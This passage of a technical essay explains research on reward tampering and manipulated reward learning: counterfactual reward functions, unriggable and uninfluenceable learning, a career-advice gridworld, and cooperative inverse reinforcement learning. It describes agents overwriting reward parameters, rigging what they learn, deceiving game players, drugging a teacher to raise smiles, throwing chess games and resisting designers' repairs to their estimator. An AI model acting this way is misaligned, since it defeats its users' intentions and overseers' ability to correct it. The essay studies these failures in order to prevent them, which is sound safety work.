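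The principle behind this answer predates the counterfactual reward function. Everitt and Hutter trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on Gödel machines, which are programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) considers an agent that chooses both its next action and the policy it will use afterwards. It proves that the agent never modifies itself if it evaluates every option with its current value function and makes a modification only when that is strictly better. The second condition means that the agent stays as it is when a modification would be equally good, and Hibbard justifies it by asking why an agent would go to the effort for no gain.

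These arguments assume that the agent plans by imagining futures with a predictive model, and that it has what Everitt and colleagues, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, call "query access". For a reward function, this means that the agent can check what reward an imagined state would get. Here, the agent must be able to run its estimator on a history that has not happened. Everitt and colleagues expected that designers could adapt most planning algorithms with a predictive model fairly easily, but that algorithms without one might be harder to adapt. An agent that learns by trial and error receives rewards from whichever estimator is running. If it happens to overwrite the estimator and its rewards go up, training will reinforce what it did.

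How the planner predicts its own later choices also matters. If it accounts for how a different estimator would change its actions, the path A₁ → L₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃ gives the agent a reason to protect its estimator, even from designers who want to repair it. If it instead plans as though it will always use the current estimator, this path disappears. Everitt and Hutter prefer the second design because users can then replace a faulty estimation process without the agent resisting.

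That design also has a weakness. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, summarises earlier results on agents that can modify themselves. Researchers proved that agents are safe if they evaluate futures with their current utility function, and showed that the "hedonistic" alternative is dangerous. Agents that ignore the effects of modifying themselves are risky because they are indifferent to their estimator, so they have no reason to corrupt it but also no reason to maintain it.

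A commenter on Armstrong's post asked whether agents lose the incentive to manipulate their beliefs if they judge futures by their current beliefs. In the diagram they do, provided that they use the current version of everything in the evaluation, including the predictive model and the stored copy of π_safe. If an agent used a later version of any of these, it could again gain by changing that part.

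### Capability, accidents and errors

Claim 5 does not depend on how capable the agent is. A more capable agent can find more ways to reach the reward function, but if the assumptions hold, using them earns it no extra reward. Everitt and Hutter therefore describe their designs as robust to reward tampering however capable the agent becomes.

Some of these assumptions are less robust than others, because an arrow omitted from the diagram can start to matter as the agent becomes more capable. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues give the example of a poker player who sneaks a look at an opponent's cards, which a model of the game would normally leave out. A reward function might also be private in practice only because the agent has not yet worked out how people respond to it. Koen Holtman, commenting on Armstrong and Gorman's post, prefers to say that cutting a path "suppresses" an incentive rather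 than removes it, since other paths may remain.

The claim also doesn't rule out accidental changes. Suppose a parameter tile lies on the shortest route to the diamond. Avoiding it would take two extra steps and reduce the agent's reward by 2, so the agent walks across it and flips the parameter. *Agent Incentives* explicitly excludes such side effects from its definition of an instrumental control incentive. Even if every optimal policy changes a variable in the same way, the agent has no such incentive unless the change helps to produce reward. The flip leaves Θ̃ unchanged, but it can mislead anyone else who relies on the implemented function. If the agent doesn't notice that it flipped the parameter, it may also conclude that the user made the change and now wants something different.

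Mistakes in the agent's model can even recreate the behaviour that the missing path was supposed to prevent. Armstrong and Gorman show this with a mobile game in which an AI chooses opponents for new players to try to maximise the new players' spending. A longsword and a flashier, more expensive mace are equally good weapons. A player who loses to an opponent with the mace comes to overrate it and buys one. To remove the incentive to mislead players, the designers have the AI predict purchases from each player's original opinion of the weapons.

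But a player who faces the mace also learns how to use it. In the AI's data, the players who have learned about the mace are the same ones who overrate it, so the AI cannot tell whether the knowledge or the overrating leads them to buy it. If its model links the purchase to the knowledge, it predicts that players will buy the mace even with their original opinions. It then keeps choosing opponents with maces, as though the designers had changed nothing. In the discussion below the post, Everitt's team agreed that an agent without a control incentive may still influence something as a side effect. They had added the word "instrumental" to the name of their concept to make this clearer. Armstrong replied that the problem was more dangerous, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the player on purpose.

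The same mistake could undermine a counterfactual reward function. Suppose the agent learns to estimate Θ̃ from episodes where it never touched the parameter tiles and the user always set them as they would have under π_safe. The tiles show the correct values of Θ̃ in all of these episodes, so the agent could learn the rule that Θ̃ is whatever the tiles show. If its current estimator uses that rule, flipping a tile raises the estimated reward, and the agent has the same reason to tamper as the standard agent.

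## What does it take for reward learning to be beyond the agent's influence?

An agent that flips a parameter tile and then adopts whatever reward function the tiles show formally looks like it is learning. It starts out unsure which reward function is right, makes an observation and becomes certain. *learning and manipulating learning*, an introduction to the work described below, makes the same point with a coin. Someone flips a coin and leaves it on a rock. An hour later the agent gets a few minutes with the coin, and its goal depends on which side is up when those minutes end. The agent can start with even odds and update on what it sees, as a good learner should, but it can also choose its goal by turning the coin over.

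*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong et al., 2020) defines two conditions that limit the agent's influence over reward learning. A learning process is unriggable if no policy can change the reward function the agent should expect to learn. It is uninfluenceable if the learned reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent's actions cannot change. The paper proves that every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

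### A child asks for career advice

In the main example, a child is unsure whether to become a banker or a doctor, and decides by asking one parent. The reward function R_B gives a reward of 10 for becoming a banker, and R_D gives a reward of 1 for becoming a doctor, because banking is the easier career to succeed in.

A history h is a sequence of actions and observations. Here it consists of one question and one answer. MB means the child asks the mother and hears "banker", and FD means the child asks the father and hears "doctor". In this framework, a reward function gives a total reward for a complete history, not a reward for each state. A learning process ρ gives the probability P(R | h, ρ) that R is the right reward function after history h. The child believes whichever parent answers, so P(R_B | h, ρ) is 1 after MB or FB, and P(R_D | h, ρ) is 1 after MD or FD.

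An environment μ determines how the world responds to the agent. The four environments in this example are μ_BB, μ_BD, μ_DB and μ_DD, where the first letter is the mother's answer and the second is the father's. The child's prior ξ assigns a probability to each environment. The learning process is the same in every row of the table below, and only the prior changes.

| What the child believes beforehand | Expected reward function if it asks the mother | Expected reward function if it asks the father | The learning process is |
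|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | R_B | R_D | riggable |
| All four environments are equally likely | ½R_B + ½R_D | ½R_B + ½R_D | unriggable but influenceable |
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | ½R_B + ½R_D | ½R_B + ½R_D | uninfluenceable |

In the first row, the child already knows both answers and chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. It will ask the mother, because R_B yields more reward.

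To define "unriggable" exactly, Armstrong and colleagues average the reward functions that are still possible after a complete history, weighting each by its probability:

e_ρ(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R

The process is unriggable if, from any partial history h_m that the agent may have reached, the following sum is the same for every policy π:

Σ_h P(h | h_m, π, ξ) e_ρ(h)

This is a version of the general rule that you cannot expect an observation to shift your beliefs in a particular direction before you make it. An agent that looks at a fair coin becomes certain of one reward function or the other, while an agent that doesn't look stays at even odds, but the average is half of each function in both cases. Setting the coin to heads changes the average, so a process that lets the agent do this is riggable.

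The definition of "uninfluenceable" requires a rule η that assigns probabilities to reward functions in each environment. The learning process must then satisfy this equation for every reward function and every complete history:

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ)

The history appears on the right-hand side only as evidence about which environment the agent is in. When the parents always agree, R_B is correct in μ_BB and R_D is correct in μ_DD, so asking either parent reveals which reward function was already correct.

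No such rule exists when all four environments are equally likely. After MB, the child is certain of R_B but could be in either μ_BB or μ_BD, so the rule must give R_B with certainty in μ_BD. After FD, the child is certain of R_D but could be in either μ_BD or μ_DD, so the rule must also give R_D with certainty in μ_BD, which is a contradiction. When the parents disagree, the child's choice of whom to ask determines its career, even though neither choice favours banking on average. Ryan Carey, commenting on *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, compared an uninfluenceable process to a treatment that has no effect on any patient, and an unriggable one to a treatment whose effects average out to zero.

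A process can easily become riggable. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that controls access to the secret parts of a forum. The bot gets a reward for admitting users who have a right to enter, which it checks by asking for a password. If it can also tell users the password, it can earn more by giving the password away while nominally asking for it.

A rule that looks cautious can have the same problem. *learning and manipulating learning* describes an AI that wants to know whether people prefer cake or death. It can ask two guards, one who lies and one who tells the truth, and it accepts a guard's answer once it is 99% sure that guard is truthful. Suppose it is 98% sure the red guard is truthful, expects that guard to say "cake", and would find death much easier to provide. It then does best to stop investigating, or to take control of the guard and force the answer "death"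 before it reaches 99%.

### Why unriggable is not enough

An unriggable process can still let the agent reverse its goal. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent is about to play chess, and a fair coin decides its colour. On heads it plays white with reward function R_W, which is 1 if white wins and 0 otherwise. On tails it plays black with R_B = 1 − R_W. Before the flip, the agent can take an action that swaps the two reward functions without swapping the colours.

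Each reward function has a probability of one half whether or not the agent makes the swap, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the agent is rewarded for losing. Against an equally strong opponent who wants to win, the agent gets an average reward of 0.5 if it plays honestly and close to 1 if it loses on purpose. It therefore inverts its goal before every game. This doesn't show up in the averages because the swap turns R_W into R_B exactly as often as it turns R_B into R_W.

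Unriggable processes that are influenceable are also fragile. In the career example, the process is unriggable only if μ_BD and μ_DB are exactly equally likely. *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* considers what happens if the child finds a parent's diary before asking anyone. Suppose the mother's diary raises the chance that she will say "banker" to 90%, while the father's chance stays at 50%. The child can now rig the process, because asking the mother makes R_B much more likely than asking the father does. Strictly, if the child might find such a diary, the process was never unriggable, because the definition covers every partial history. If the parents always agree, the diary doesn't let the child rig the process, because it changes both parents' expected answers equally.

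Despite these differences, Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse, their Theorem 4. Let ρ be unriggable for a prior ξ. Then there is another process ρ′, with another set of environments and a prior ξ′ over them, such that:

- P(o | h a, ξ) = P(o | h a, ξ′) for every history h, action a and next observation o, so the agent's experience follows the same probabilities;
- Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ′) R for every complete history h, so the two processes have the same expected reward function;
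- ρ′ is uninfluenceable for ξ′.

The new set of environments can always be the set of all deterministic ones. *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* illustrates the theorem with a ghost that possesses the parent the child has chosen to ask and gives its own opinion. All four histories are exactly as likely as they were with four equally likely environments, but now the ghost's opinion alone determines the answer, whichever parent the child asks.

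The theorem does not make an unriggable process safe. Armstrong and colleagues note that ρ and ρ′ lead to the same optimal behaviour because they have the same expected reward function. This also applies to the chess player. Suppose a hidden fact determines from the start which colour should win, and the coin lands so that the agent plays that colour if it doesn't make the swap and the other colour if it does. Every history has the same probability as before, and nothing the agent does affects the reward function. The swap now changes the agent's colour instead of its goal, but the agent still makes the swap and loses on purpose.

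Uninfluenceability is therefore a property of a learning process together with a set of environments, and nobody can infer it from the agent's behaviour. In a comment on *learning and manipulating learning*, one reader raised the related concern that the definitions constrain the agent's prior, not the world. The reader argued that if people can change the reward function but the prior rules this out, the agent has a strange picture of its surroundings and may behave inefficiently or unsafely.

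### Giving up reward under every goal

A riggable process can reverse the agent's goal or, more strangely, lead the agent to choose an action that is worse under every reward function it is considering. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother now reduces the reward by 1 whichever career is right.

| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
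|---|---|---|
| Total reward under R_B | 9 | 10 |
| Total reward under R_D | 0 | 1 |
| Reward function the child ends up with | R_B | R_D |
| Reward the child expects | 9 | 1 |

Asking the father gives 1 more reward whether the child will become a banker or a doctor. But the child asks the mother, because this gives it a reward function that yields 9 instead of one that yields 1.

Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy π′ sacrifices reward with certainty relative to another policy π if R(h) > R(h′) for every reward function R that the process could select, every history h possible under π, and every history h′ possible under π′. They prove that an agent that maximises the value of an unriggable process never sacrifices reward in this way. This holds for the chess player because R_W and R_B always add up to 1, so no outcome can be better than another under both.

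Riggable processes are always close to this failure. A relabelling, written σ, replaces each reward function with another but keeps the rules for selecting them, so the answer that used to select R now selects σ(R). It has to be affine, which means that it preserves weighted averages, and it has to keep different functions different. Theorem 7 can then be written as:

ρ is riggable ⇔ for some affine relabelling σ, the optimal policy for σ∘ρ sacrifices reward with certainty

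Here σ∘ρ is the learning process after relabelling. The penalty for asking the mother is one such relabelling of the original career example, since it subtracts 1 from both reward functions whenever the child asks her.

The proof uses the same trick for any riggable process. Armstrong and colleagues find the last point in an episode where the agent's next action, a or a′, affects which reward function it can expect. They relabel the functions so that each gives 1 less reward after a than after a′. They also make the function expected after a give 2 more reward than the one expected after a′. The agent gains 2 from the better function and loses 1 from the worse action, so it chooses a.

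However, not every riggable agent sacrifices reward. In the original career example, the child loses no reward by asking the mother. Whether the failure occurs depends on the numbers in the reward functions, so a designer who wants to rule it out for all possible numbers needs an unriggable process.

### Making a learning process uninfluenceable

The policy counterfactual of Armstrong and O'Rourke, which they used for the wristband robot, was an early version of the construction. Suppose people will give an agent the reward function R₁ if an event X happens, such as someone pressing a button, and R₀ if it doesn't. If the agent can affect the button, it can rig the choice. Armstrong and O'Rourke replace X with another event, Y, that X would have happened if the agent had followed the safe policy. After history h, the probability of Y is:

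P(Y | h) = Σ_s P(s₀ = s | h) × P(X | s₀ = s, π_safe)

Here s₀ is the state of the world before the agent acted, which the agent infers from what it has seen. The agent's reward function is P(Y | h) R₁ + (1 − P(Y | h)) R₀. The drawback is that pressing the real button no longer sets the goal. For people who want control in the real world, the same paper proposes a different method, the causal counterfactual.

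Armstrong and colleagues extended this from a choice between two reward functions to any learning process ρ. For each environment μ, they define a rule, here called η_safe:

P(R | η_safe, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π_safe, μ) P(R | h, ρ)

In each environment μ, the safe policy would produce each history with some probability, and ρ gives the reward functions the agent would learn from that history. Averaging over the histories gives η_safe, the probability of each reward function in that environment. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it combines η_safe with its beliefs about μ, using the equation that defines an uninfluenceable process.

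A short calculation confirms that the agent's real policy π cannot change the result in expectation. The expected probability of a reward function R at the end of the episode is:

Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) Σ_μ P(R | η_safe, μ) P(μ | h, ξ)

= Σ_μ P(R | η_safe, μ) Σ_h P(μ | h, ξ) P(h | π, ξ)

= Σ_μ P(R | η_safe, μ) P(μ | ξ)

The first step changes the order of the sums. The second holds because the agent's beliefs about the environment, averaged over everything it might observe, equal its prior beliefs. The last line contains π_safe, inside η_safe, but not π. The same calculation works from any partial history, with the agent's beliefs at that point in place of the prior.

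If the child's safe policy is to ask the mother, η_safe gives R_B in μ_BB and μ_BD and R_D in the other two environments. Asking the father can then be useful only as evidence of what the mother would say. The child can infer her answer from his if the parents always agree, but learns nothing about it if all four environments are equally likely.

In the chess example, the natural safe policy is to leave the goal alone. Suppose the coin would land the same way whatever the agent does. If the agent makes the swap and sees heads, it infers that it would also have seen heads under the safe policy. Its reward function is therefore R_W. Since it is playing white, it has to try to win, and it gains nothing from the swap.

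But the result is different if, in the agent's model, a hidden fact determines how the coin lands. Heads after a swap then means that the safe policy would have produced tails, so the agent plays white but is rewarded if black wins, and it again has a reason to lose on purpose. Both models give every history the same probability, so the agent cannot tell them apart by observation. Armstrong and O'Rourke define the policy counterfactual relative to a chosen world model, which may be any model that the agent cannot distinguish from the original. The proof that the result is unriggable does not depend on this choice, but the agent's behaviour can.

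Armstrong and colleagues also describe a purely algebraic method, which adds a correction to the reward function after each action so that the expected reward function stays the same. Suppose one action always selects R, while another selects R or R′ by a fair coin flip. If the first action is the default, the method leaves R in place after it. After the second, it replaces R with 1.5R − 0.5R′ and R′ with 0.5R + 0.5R′, which average to R. The corrected process is unriggable, but when the coin flip selects R, the agent now earns more by doing badly according to R′. The counterfactual construction mixes reward functions only with positive weights, so it never gives the agent this reason to work against one of them.

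### Uninfluenceable learning can still learn the wrong thing

*Reward function learning*, a 2018 post that develops the same framework, warns that a learning process can be uninfluenceable and still be bad. A process that always returns the same reward function is uninfluenceable, and so is one that finds out what an adult wants and then does the opposite. In the post's example, a robot has to find out whether to cook or wash and can ask either an adult or an infant who answers at random. The learning processes "ask the adult" and "ask the infant" are both uninfluenceable.

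The property also doesn't prevent an agent from manipulating people for other reasons. The reader who questioned the prior in *learning and manipulating learning* gives the example of a fixed reward function that counts how often a human teacher smiles. The agent can't change this function, but it has a strong reason to give the teacher drugs that cause smiling.

A reward function taken from the user at the start is also beyond the agent's influence, like the note written an hour ago in Armstrong's illustration. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* describes a therapy chatbot trained to satisfy the preferences that a user called Charlie has on the first day. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought on that day, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, even if he would later have questioned them. The paper calls this "reward lock-in". It compares eight objectives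 for AI systems whose users can change their minds, and finds that every one either leads to undesirable influence or is too risk-averse to be practical.

Human feedback creates a further difficulty because the definition of "uninfluenceable" needs a fact for the agent to learn, and people may not have settled preferences before someone asks. In the discussion below *Reward function learning*, Armstrong distinguishes three things that happen when an AI asks a person about their preferences: the AI learns about them, the person learns about them too, and the person forms new ones. He argues that nobody can cleanly separate these effects, and that an AI can use the formation of new preferences both to help people and to manipulate them.

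A commenter replied that the AI could treat preferences as an ordinary prediction problem, learning from examples that people have labelled and asking about the cases where an answer would be most informative. Armstrong objected that the AI might look for a series of questions that leads people to an extreme answer. The commenter answered that the AI would gain nothing by this if it could never expect a series of questions to change its estimate on average. Armstrong pointed out that this condition is the definition of unriggable, so the proposal assumes the property that designers would have to build.

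The counterfactual construction avoids part of this problem because the agent always has a fact to learn, namely what the process would have returned under the safe policy. Whether that is the right fact depends on the original process and the choice of safe policy.

### The career example as an experiment

Armstrong and colleagues tested their definitions in a gridworld four squares wide and three high. The father is one square west of the agent's starting square and the mother is two squares east of it. A pile of money, worth 10 under R_B, is directly north of the starting square, and a stethoscope, worth 1 under R_D, is directly south. Every move gives a reward of -0.1 under both functions. An episode ends when the agent reaches the money or the stethoscope, walks into a wall, or has taken ten steps.

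The standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it visits. Until then, its reward function is half R_B and half R_D. The counterfactual agent's safe policy is to go east three times, which takes it to the mother and then into the wall. Its reward function is therefore the answer the mother would give if it followed that policy, which Armstrong and colleagues define as correct.

They trained both agents with Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action in each state by trial and error, and repeated each setup 1,000 times. Each of the 36 states consisted of the agent's position and its current belief about the reward function. *Reward function learning* warns that Q-learning can fail with a riggable process, because a later change in the reward function can alter the value of rewards already collected. This gridworld avoids this problem because the two reward functions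 differ only on the last move.

The table gives the total reward per episode under the best policy each agent learned. The nominal reward uses the reward function that the standard agent ended up with, and the true reward uses the mother's answer.

| What the parents will say | Counterfactual agent | Standard agent, nominal | Standard agent, true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
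| Both "doctor" | 0.9 | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.0 | 5.2 | 2.45 |
| Both the same, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother is sure to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the counterfactual agent goes straight north for the money. The standard agent can already predict the mother's answer from its training, but it takes four extra moves to ask her first because its reward function becomes R_B only if it asks. Going straight north would be better under both reward functions, so the detour is also a case of sacrificing reward with certainty.

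If both parents are sure to say "doctor", the standard agent avoids asking them. Without asking, its reward function still gives half its weight to money, so going north earns ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, while asking the father and fetching the stethoscope would earn only 0.7. But the correct reward function is R_D, under which money is worth nothing, so the agent's true reward is −0.1, the penalty for one move. The counterfactual agent goes south and earns 0.9.

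With all four combinations equally likely, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. It earns 9.7 or 0.7, depending on the answer, for an average of 5.2. But the father disagrees with the mother half the time, and then the agent fetches the wrong object and gets a true reward of −0.3. Its true average is ½ × 5.2 + ½ × (−0.3) = 2.45. The counterfactual agent makes the longer trip to ask the mother and averages 5.0. When the parents always agree, both agents ask the father, since his answer is as good as hers.

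The experiment shows that Q-learning finds the odd behaviour the theory predicts, but it's weak evidence that the counterfactual agent is better at doing what people want, because that agent's own reward function was the standard of correctness. If the father's answer had been correct, the ranking in the third row would be reversed. The standard agent would have a true average of 5.2, while the counterfactual agent, still asking the mother, would average ½ × 5.0 + ½ × (−0.5) = 2.25.

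Even the counterfactual agent's visit to the mother depends on the sizes of the rewards and penalties. The agent would average 4.9 by taking the money without asking her, only 0.1 less than it gets by asking. If the penalty per move were above 0.125 instead of 0.1, it would score higher by not asking, although it would then fetch the wrong object half the time.

The gridworld also leaves out most of what makes reward learning difficult. The parents' answers are fixed in advance, so the agent can choose whom to ask but cannot persuade or deceive anyone. The agent also does not have to work out what "asking" or "a parent" means, which Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge could be a serious problem for a real system. Because the safe policy always ends at the mother's square, the designers could replace the counterfactual calculation with a single instruction to go by what she says.

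## What must the agent infer, and can it be learned from data?

In the career gridworld, the agent only has to find out what the mother would say, and her answer never changes. In most settings, the agent sees only the real history and has to infer how a person would have behaved in a different one, which requires a model of the person. Everitt and Hutter argue for the counterfactual reward function over its closest rival, direct learning, mainly on the grounds that an agent can learn this model from data.

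### From one update to a prediction

The pseudo-code outlined earlier needs two inputs from its designers besides π_safe. One is a prior, P(Θ*), the probability of each possible intended reward function before the agent has seen anything. The other is a predictive model of how states and implemented reward functions would unfold if the user had the wishes Θ* and the agent followed a policy π. When the agent holds the real history fixed and varies Θ*, the same model serves as a likelihood, which measures how well each possible set of wishes explains what happened. Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior, the agent's updated belief about the user's wishes:

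P(Θ* | history) ∝ P(Θ*) × P(history | Θ*)

The sign ∝ means that the agent rescales the products so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the gridworld with a user tile has only two possible reward functions. "Diamonds" gives +1 for each diamond in the goal area and −1 for each rock, and "rocks" does the reverse. The user is equally likely to want either. Unlike the user in the earlier example, this one makes mistakes. On each visit from the agent, the user chooses the function they want with probability 0.9 and the other one with probability 0.1. The safe policy goes straight to the user. The real agent explores a few tiles first, arrives later, and sees the user choose "diamonds". Its belief that the user wants diamonds rises from 0.5 to:

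(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

Now suppose the agent itself set the parameter tiles to "diamonds". The tiles would then read "diamonds" whatever the user wanted, so the likelihood is 1 in both cases and the belief stays at 0.5.

The last step is to simulate the user under π_safe. After the genuine update, the agent is 90% sure that the simulated user wants diamonds, and such a user would choose correctly 90% of the time. There is a 10% chance that the simulated user wants rocks, and such a user would choose "diamonds" by mistake 10% of the time. The probability that the counterfactual function is "diamonds" is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and a diamond in the goal area is worth 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64 per step. If the agent wrote the setting itself, the probability is 0.5 and a diamond is worth nothing on average, so the agent has a reason to visit the user but not to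 use the tiles.

This depends on a likelihood that takes the agent's own actions into account. If the inference treated every setting as the user's choice, an agent that wrote "rocks" would conclude that the user would have chosen "rocks" under π_safe with probability 0.82. The grid has two rocks and one diamond, so the agent would gain by writing "rocks". Everitt and Hutter (2018) warn of this problem in systems that use one model to predict future data and another, which treats the data as more reliable, to interpret it. Using the same model for both avoids the problem.

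### Direct learning and the likelihood problem

Direct learning treats the intended reward function as a hidden fact and uses it to score the real states. The agent maximises the expected sum of R(Sₜ; Θ*) and treats whatever the user provides as evidence about Θ*. The best-known version is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016. In this version, a person and a machine share a reward function that only the person knows. The evidence may be the person's actions, demonstrations of the task, comparisons between two courses of behaviour, or spoken instructions. In the example, a direct learner would stop at the posterior of 0.9 and value a diamond at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 per step.

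Direct learning offers much the same protection against tampering. Everitt and Hutter argue that, under assumptions parallel to the three behind Claim 5, a direct learner's only possible instrumental goal for the user's data is to make it more informative about the intended reward function.

The agent can't learn the likelihood, P(Dₜ₊₁ | Θ*, Sₜ, Aₜ), from experience, where Dₜ₊₁ is the next piece of data from the user. To estimate it, the agent would need to see both what users chose and what they wanted, but it never sees what they wanted. Suppose users are contrary and choose the opposite of what they want 90% of the time. If half of them want diamonds, half of all updates still read "diamonds", just as they would if users usually chose what they wanted. But a direct learner that assumes users are contrary will be 90% sure that the user wants rocks after a "diamonds" update. No data of this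 kind can show which likelihood is right, so the designers have to specify it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest deriving the likelihood by assuming that people are roughly rational. A "Boltzmann-rational" user chooses an option d with probability proportional to exp(β Q(d, Θ*)), where Q measures how well the option serves the user's wishes and β measures how reliably the user picks good options. If one of two options is worth Δ more, the user picks it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)). A reliability of 0.9 corresponds to βΔ = ln 9 ≈ 2.2. This assumption rules out contrary users, but the designers still have to choose β.

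The formula also describes only choices the user made. Everitt and Hutter point out that it does not model data the agent has tampered with, because corrupted data need not look like anyone's rational choice. In the gridworld, the designers can add a rule that a setting written by the agent has a likelihood of 1 under either wish. They would need a similar rule for every other way of corrupting the data, including ways they have not thought of.

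The problem is worse when the user provides only a number for the current situation, because the hypothesis that the situation is good and the hypothesis that it corrupts the number can predict exactly the same data. Everitt and Hutter recommend "decoupled" data, which carries information about situations other than the present one, such as a user's judgement of a plan the agent has not yet carried out. The agent can then compare what it learns in different situations, so one corrupted source no longer determines its conclusion.

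### Does the counterfactual method avoid the problem?

Everitt and Hutter claim that a counterfactual agent can learn what it needs from data, because its target, Θ̃, is an implemented reward function and the agent can watch implemented reward functions change. But their pseudo-code starts from a prior over Θ* and a likelihood given Θ*, the same two inputs that a direct learner cannot learn, so an agent that followed it literally would have the same problem.

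Contrary users show what is right about the claim. If users choose the opposite of what they want 90% of the time, a "diamonds" update leaves only a 10% chance that the user wants diamonds. Under π_safe, the same user would choose "diamonds" with probability 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, as before. Whether users are contrary therefore changes the direct learner's answer but not the counterfactual agent's. In the counterfactual calculation, Θ* is only a label for whatever makes the same person behave similarly in both histories, so swapping the labels makes no difference.

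Designers can measure this similarity by having each user set the reward function on two visits. If the mistakes are independent, a user with a reliability of 0.9 makes the same choice twice 82% of the time. At a reliability of 0.7, the figure is 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. A single visit per user could not distinguish these cases, because half the updates would be "diamonds" in both.

The 2018 version of the method, which trains a reward predictor on data simulated under a default policy, π_default, leaves out the intended reward function altogether. It scores a history h as follows:

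Σ P(d̃ | h, π_default) × RP(h | d̃)

The sum runs over the possible sets of data d̃, and RP(h | d̃) is the score the predictor gives h after training on d̃. Everitt and Hutter note that the predictor does not have to be a Bayesian reasoner. The agent only has to judge what data it would have received under a different policy, and it can observe data but not wishes.

But this agent adopts whatever the user would have chosen, including the mistakes. It would bring diamonds to contrary users who want rocks but would choose diamonds, whereas a direct learner with the right likelihood would bring them rocks. The counterfactual method predicts what people would do instead of inferring what they want, and it relies on the safe policy to make the two match.

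### One update, several counterfactuals

The figure of 0.82 also assumes that whether the user makes a mistake in the counterfactual history is independent of whether they made one in the actual history. This makes sense if mistakes are slips of the finger. But if they come from misreading the control panel, and a user who misreads it would do so whenever the agent arrived, the user would make the same choice in both histories. After a "diamonds" update, the counterfactual function would then be "diamonds" with probability 1. At the other extreme, a user who errs in one history might never err in the other. The two choices would then differ in 10% + 10% = 20% of cases, which gives a probability of 0.8.

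The published pseudo-code always resamples the mistake, because it carries over only the first state and the user's wishes. If the real agent had followed π_safe exactly, the real and counterfactual histories would be identical and the correct answer would be 1, but the pseudo-code would still give 0.82.

More data of the ordinary kind cannot settle which model is right. Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, and the example contains one of each:

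- **Association:** how often do users choose "diamonds" in the episodes where the agent happens to arrive late?
- **Intervention:** how often would users choose "diamonds" if the designers made the agent go straight to them?
- **Counterfactual:** this user chose "diamonds" when the agent arrived late. What would the same user have chosen if it had come straight away?

The agent can learn associations from records and the effects of interventions from experiments, but it can't learn from either which of the three models of the user's mistakes is correct. In all three, people who want diamonds choose "diamonds" 90% of the time, whether the agent comes early or late. The models differ only in how the choice a person would make if the agent came early relates to the choice the same person would make on the same occasion if it came late, and each episode shows only one of those choices.

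Shpitser and Pearl (2012) give the general result in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*. Let X be a direct cause of Y, and let P(y_x, y′_x′) be the probability that Y would take the value y if someone set X to x, and the value y′ if someone set X to x′. Even the results of every possible experiment do not determine this probability. They prove such results by building two models that give the same results for all experiments but different probabilities for the counterfactual, as the models of the careless user do. They also give a complete test, based on the causal graph, for whether experiments can determine a given counterfactual.

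Some counterfactuals can be tested by experiment. When there are only two possible treatments, experiments can show how the people who received one would have fared, on average, under the other. This does not help the agent, because the agent's inference also takes into account how the user responded. Every counterfactual is testable in a linear model, but an either-or choice between reward functions is not linear. The problem also disappears if the agent's behaviour has no effect on the user's choice, because the actual and counterfactual choices are then the same. But the counterfactual reward function is meant for cases where the agent does affect that choice.

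The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 2000 that researchers should avoid counterfactuals because nobody can test them directly. Shpitser and Pearl reply that only a theory of counterfactuals can show which ones are testable, and what further assumptions would make the others testable. Unlike scientists, an agent's designers can stipulate either that mistakes are drawn afresh or that they carry over, and both options give the agent a definite objective. The choice still affects what the agent does. In the table, a diamond in the goal area earns 1 if the function is "diamonds", and the last three columns show the diamond's expected reward per step for different losses if the function is "rocks".

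| After a genuine "diamonds" update | Probability of "diamonds" | Loss of 1 | Loss of 6 | Loss of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Counterfactual, mistake drawn afresh | 0.82 | 0.64 | −0.26 | −1.34 |
| Counterfactual, same mistake carries over | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a loss of 1, all three agents bring in the diamond. If the user really is right 90% of the time, the first row gives the user's expected benefit. With a loss of 6, the agent that draws the mistake again leaves the diamond outside, even though the user would gain on average from having it. With a loss of 12, the agent that carries the mistake over brings the diamond in, even though the user would lose on average.

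This choice does not bring back the incentive to tamper, as long as the agent cannot influence Θ̃ in the model. Before the visit, both counterfactual agents give "diamonds" a probability of ½, because ½ × 0.82 + ½ × 0.18 = ½ and ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, prove more generally that averaging the counterfactual predictions for a new policy over all the histories that might have occurred gives the expected reward from running that policy.

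### Choosing a model, or bounding the answer

Researchers who need a single answer usually assume a particular causal mechanism. Oberst and Sontag use the Gumbel-max model, in which each option j has a probability pⱼ that depends on the circumstances and a random number gⱼ that does not. The option with the highest log pⱼ + gⱼ occurs. To infer what would have happened in other circumstances, they change the probabilities but keep the random numbers that fit what did happen.

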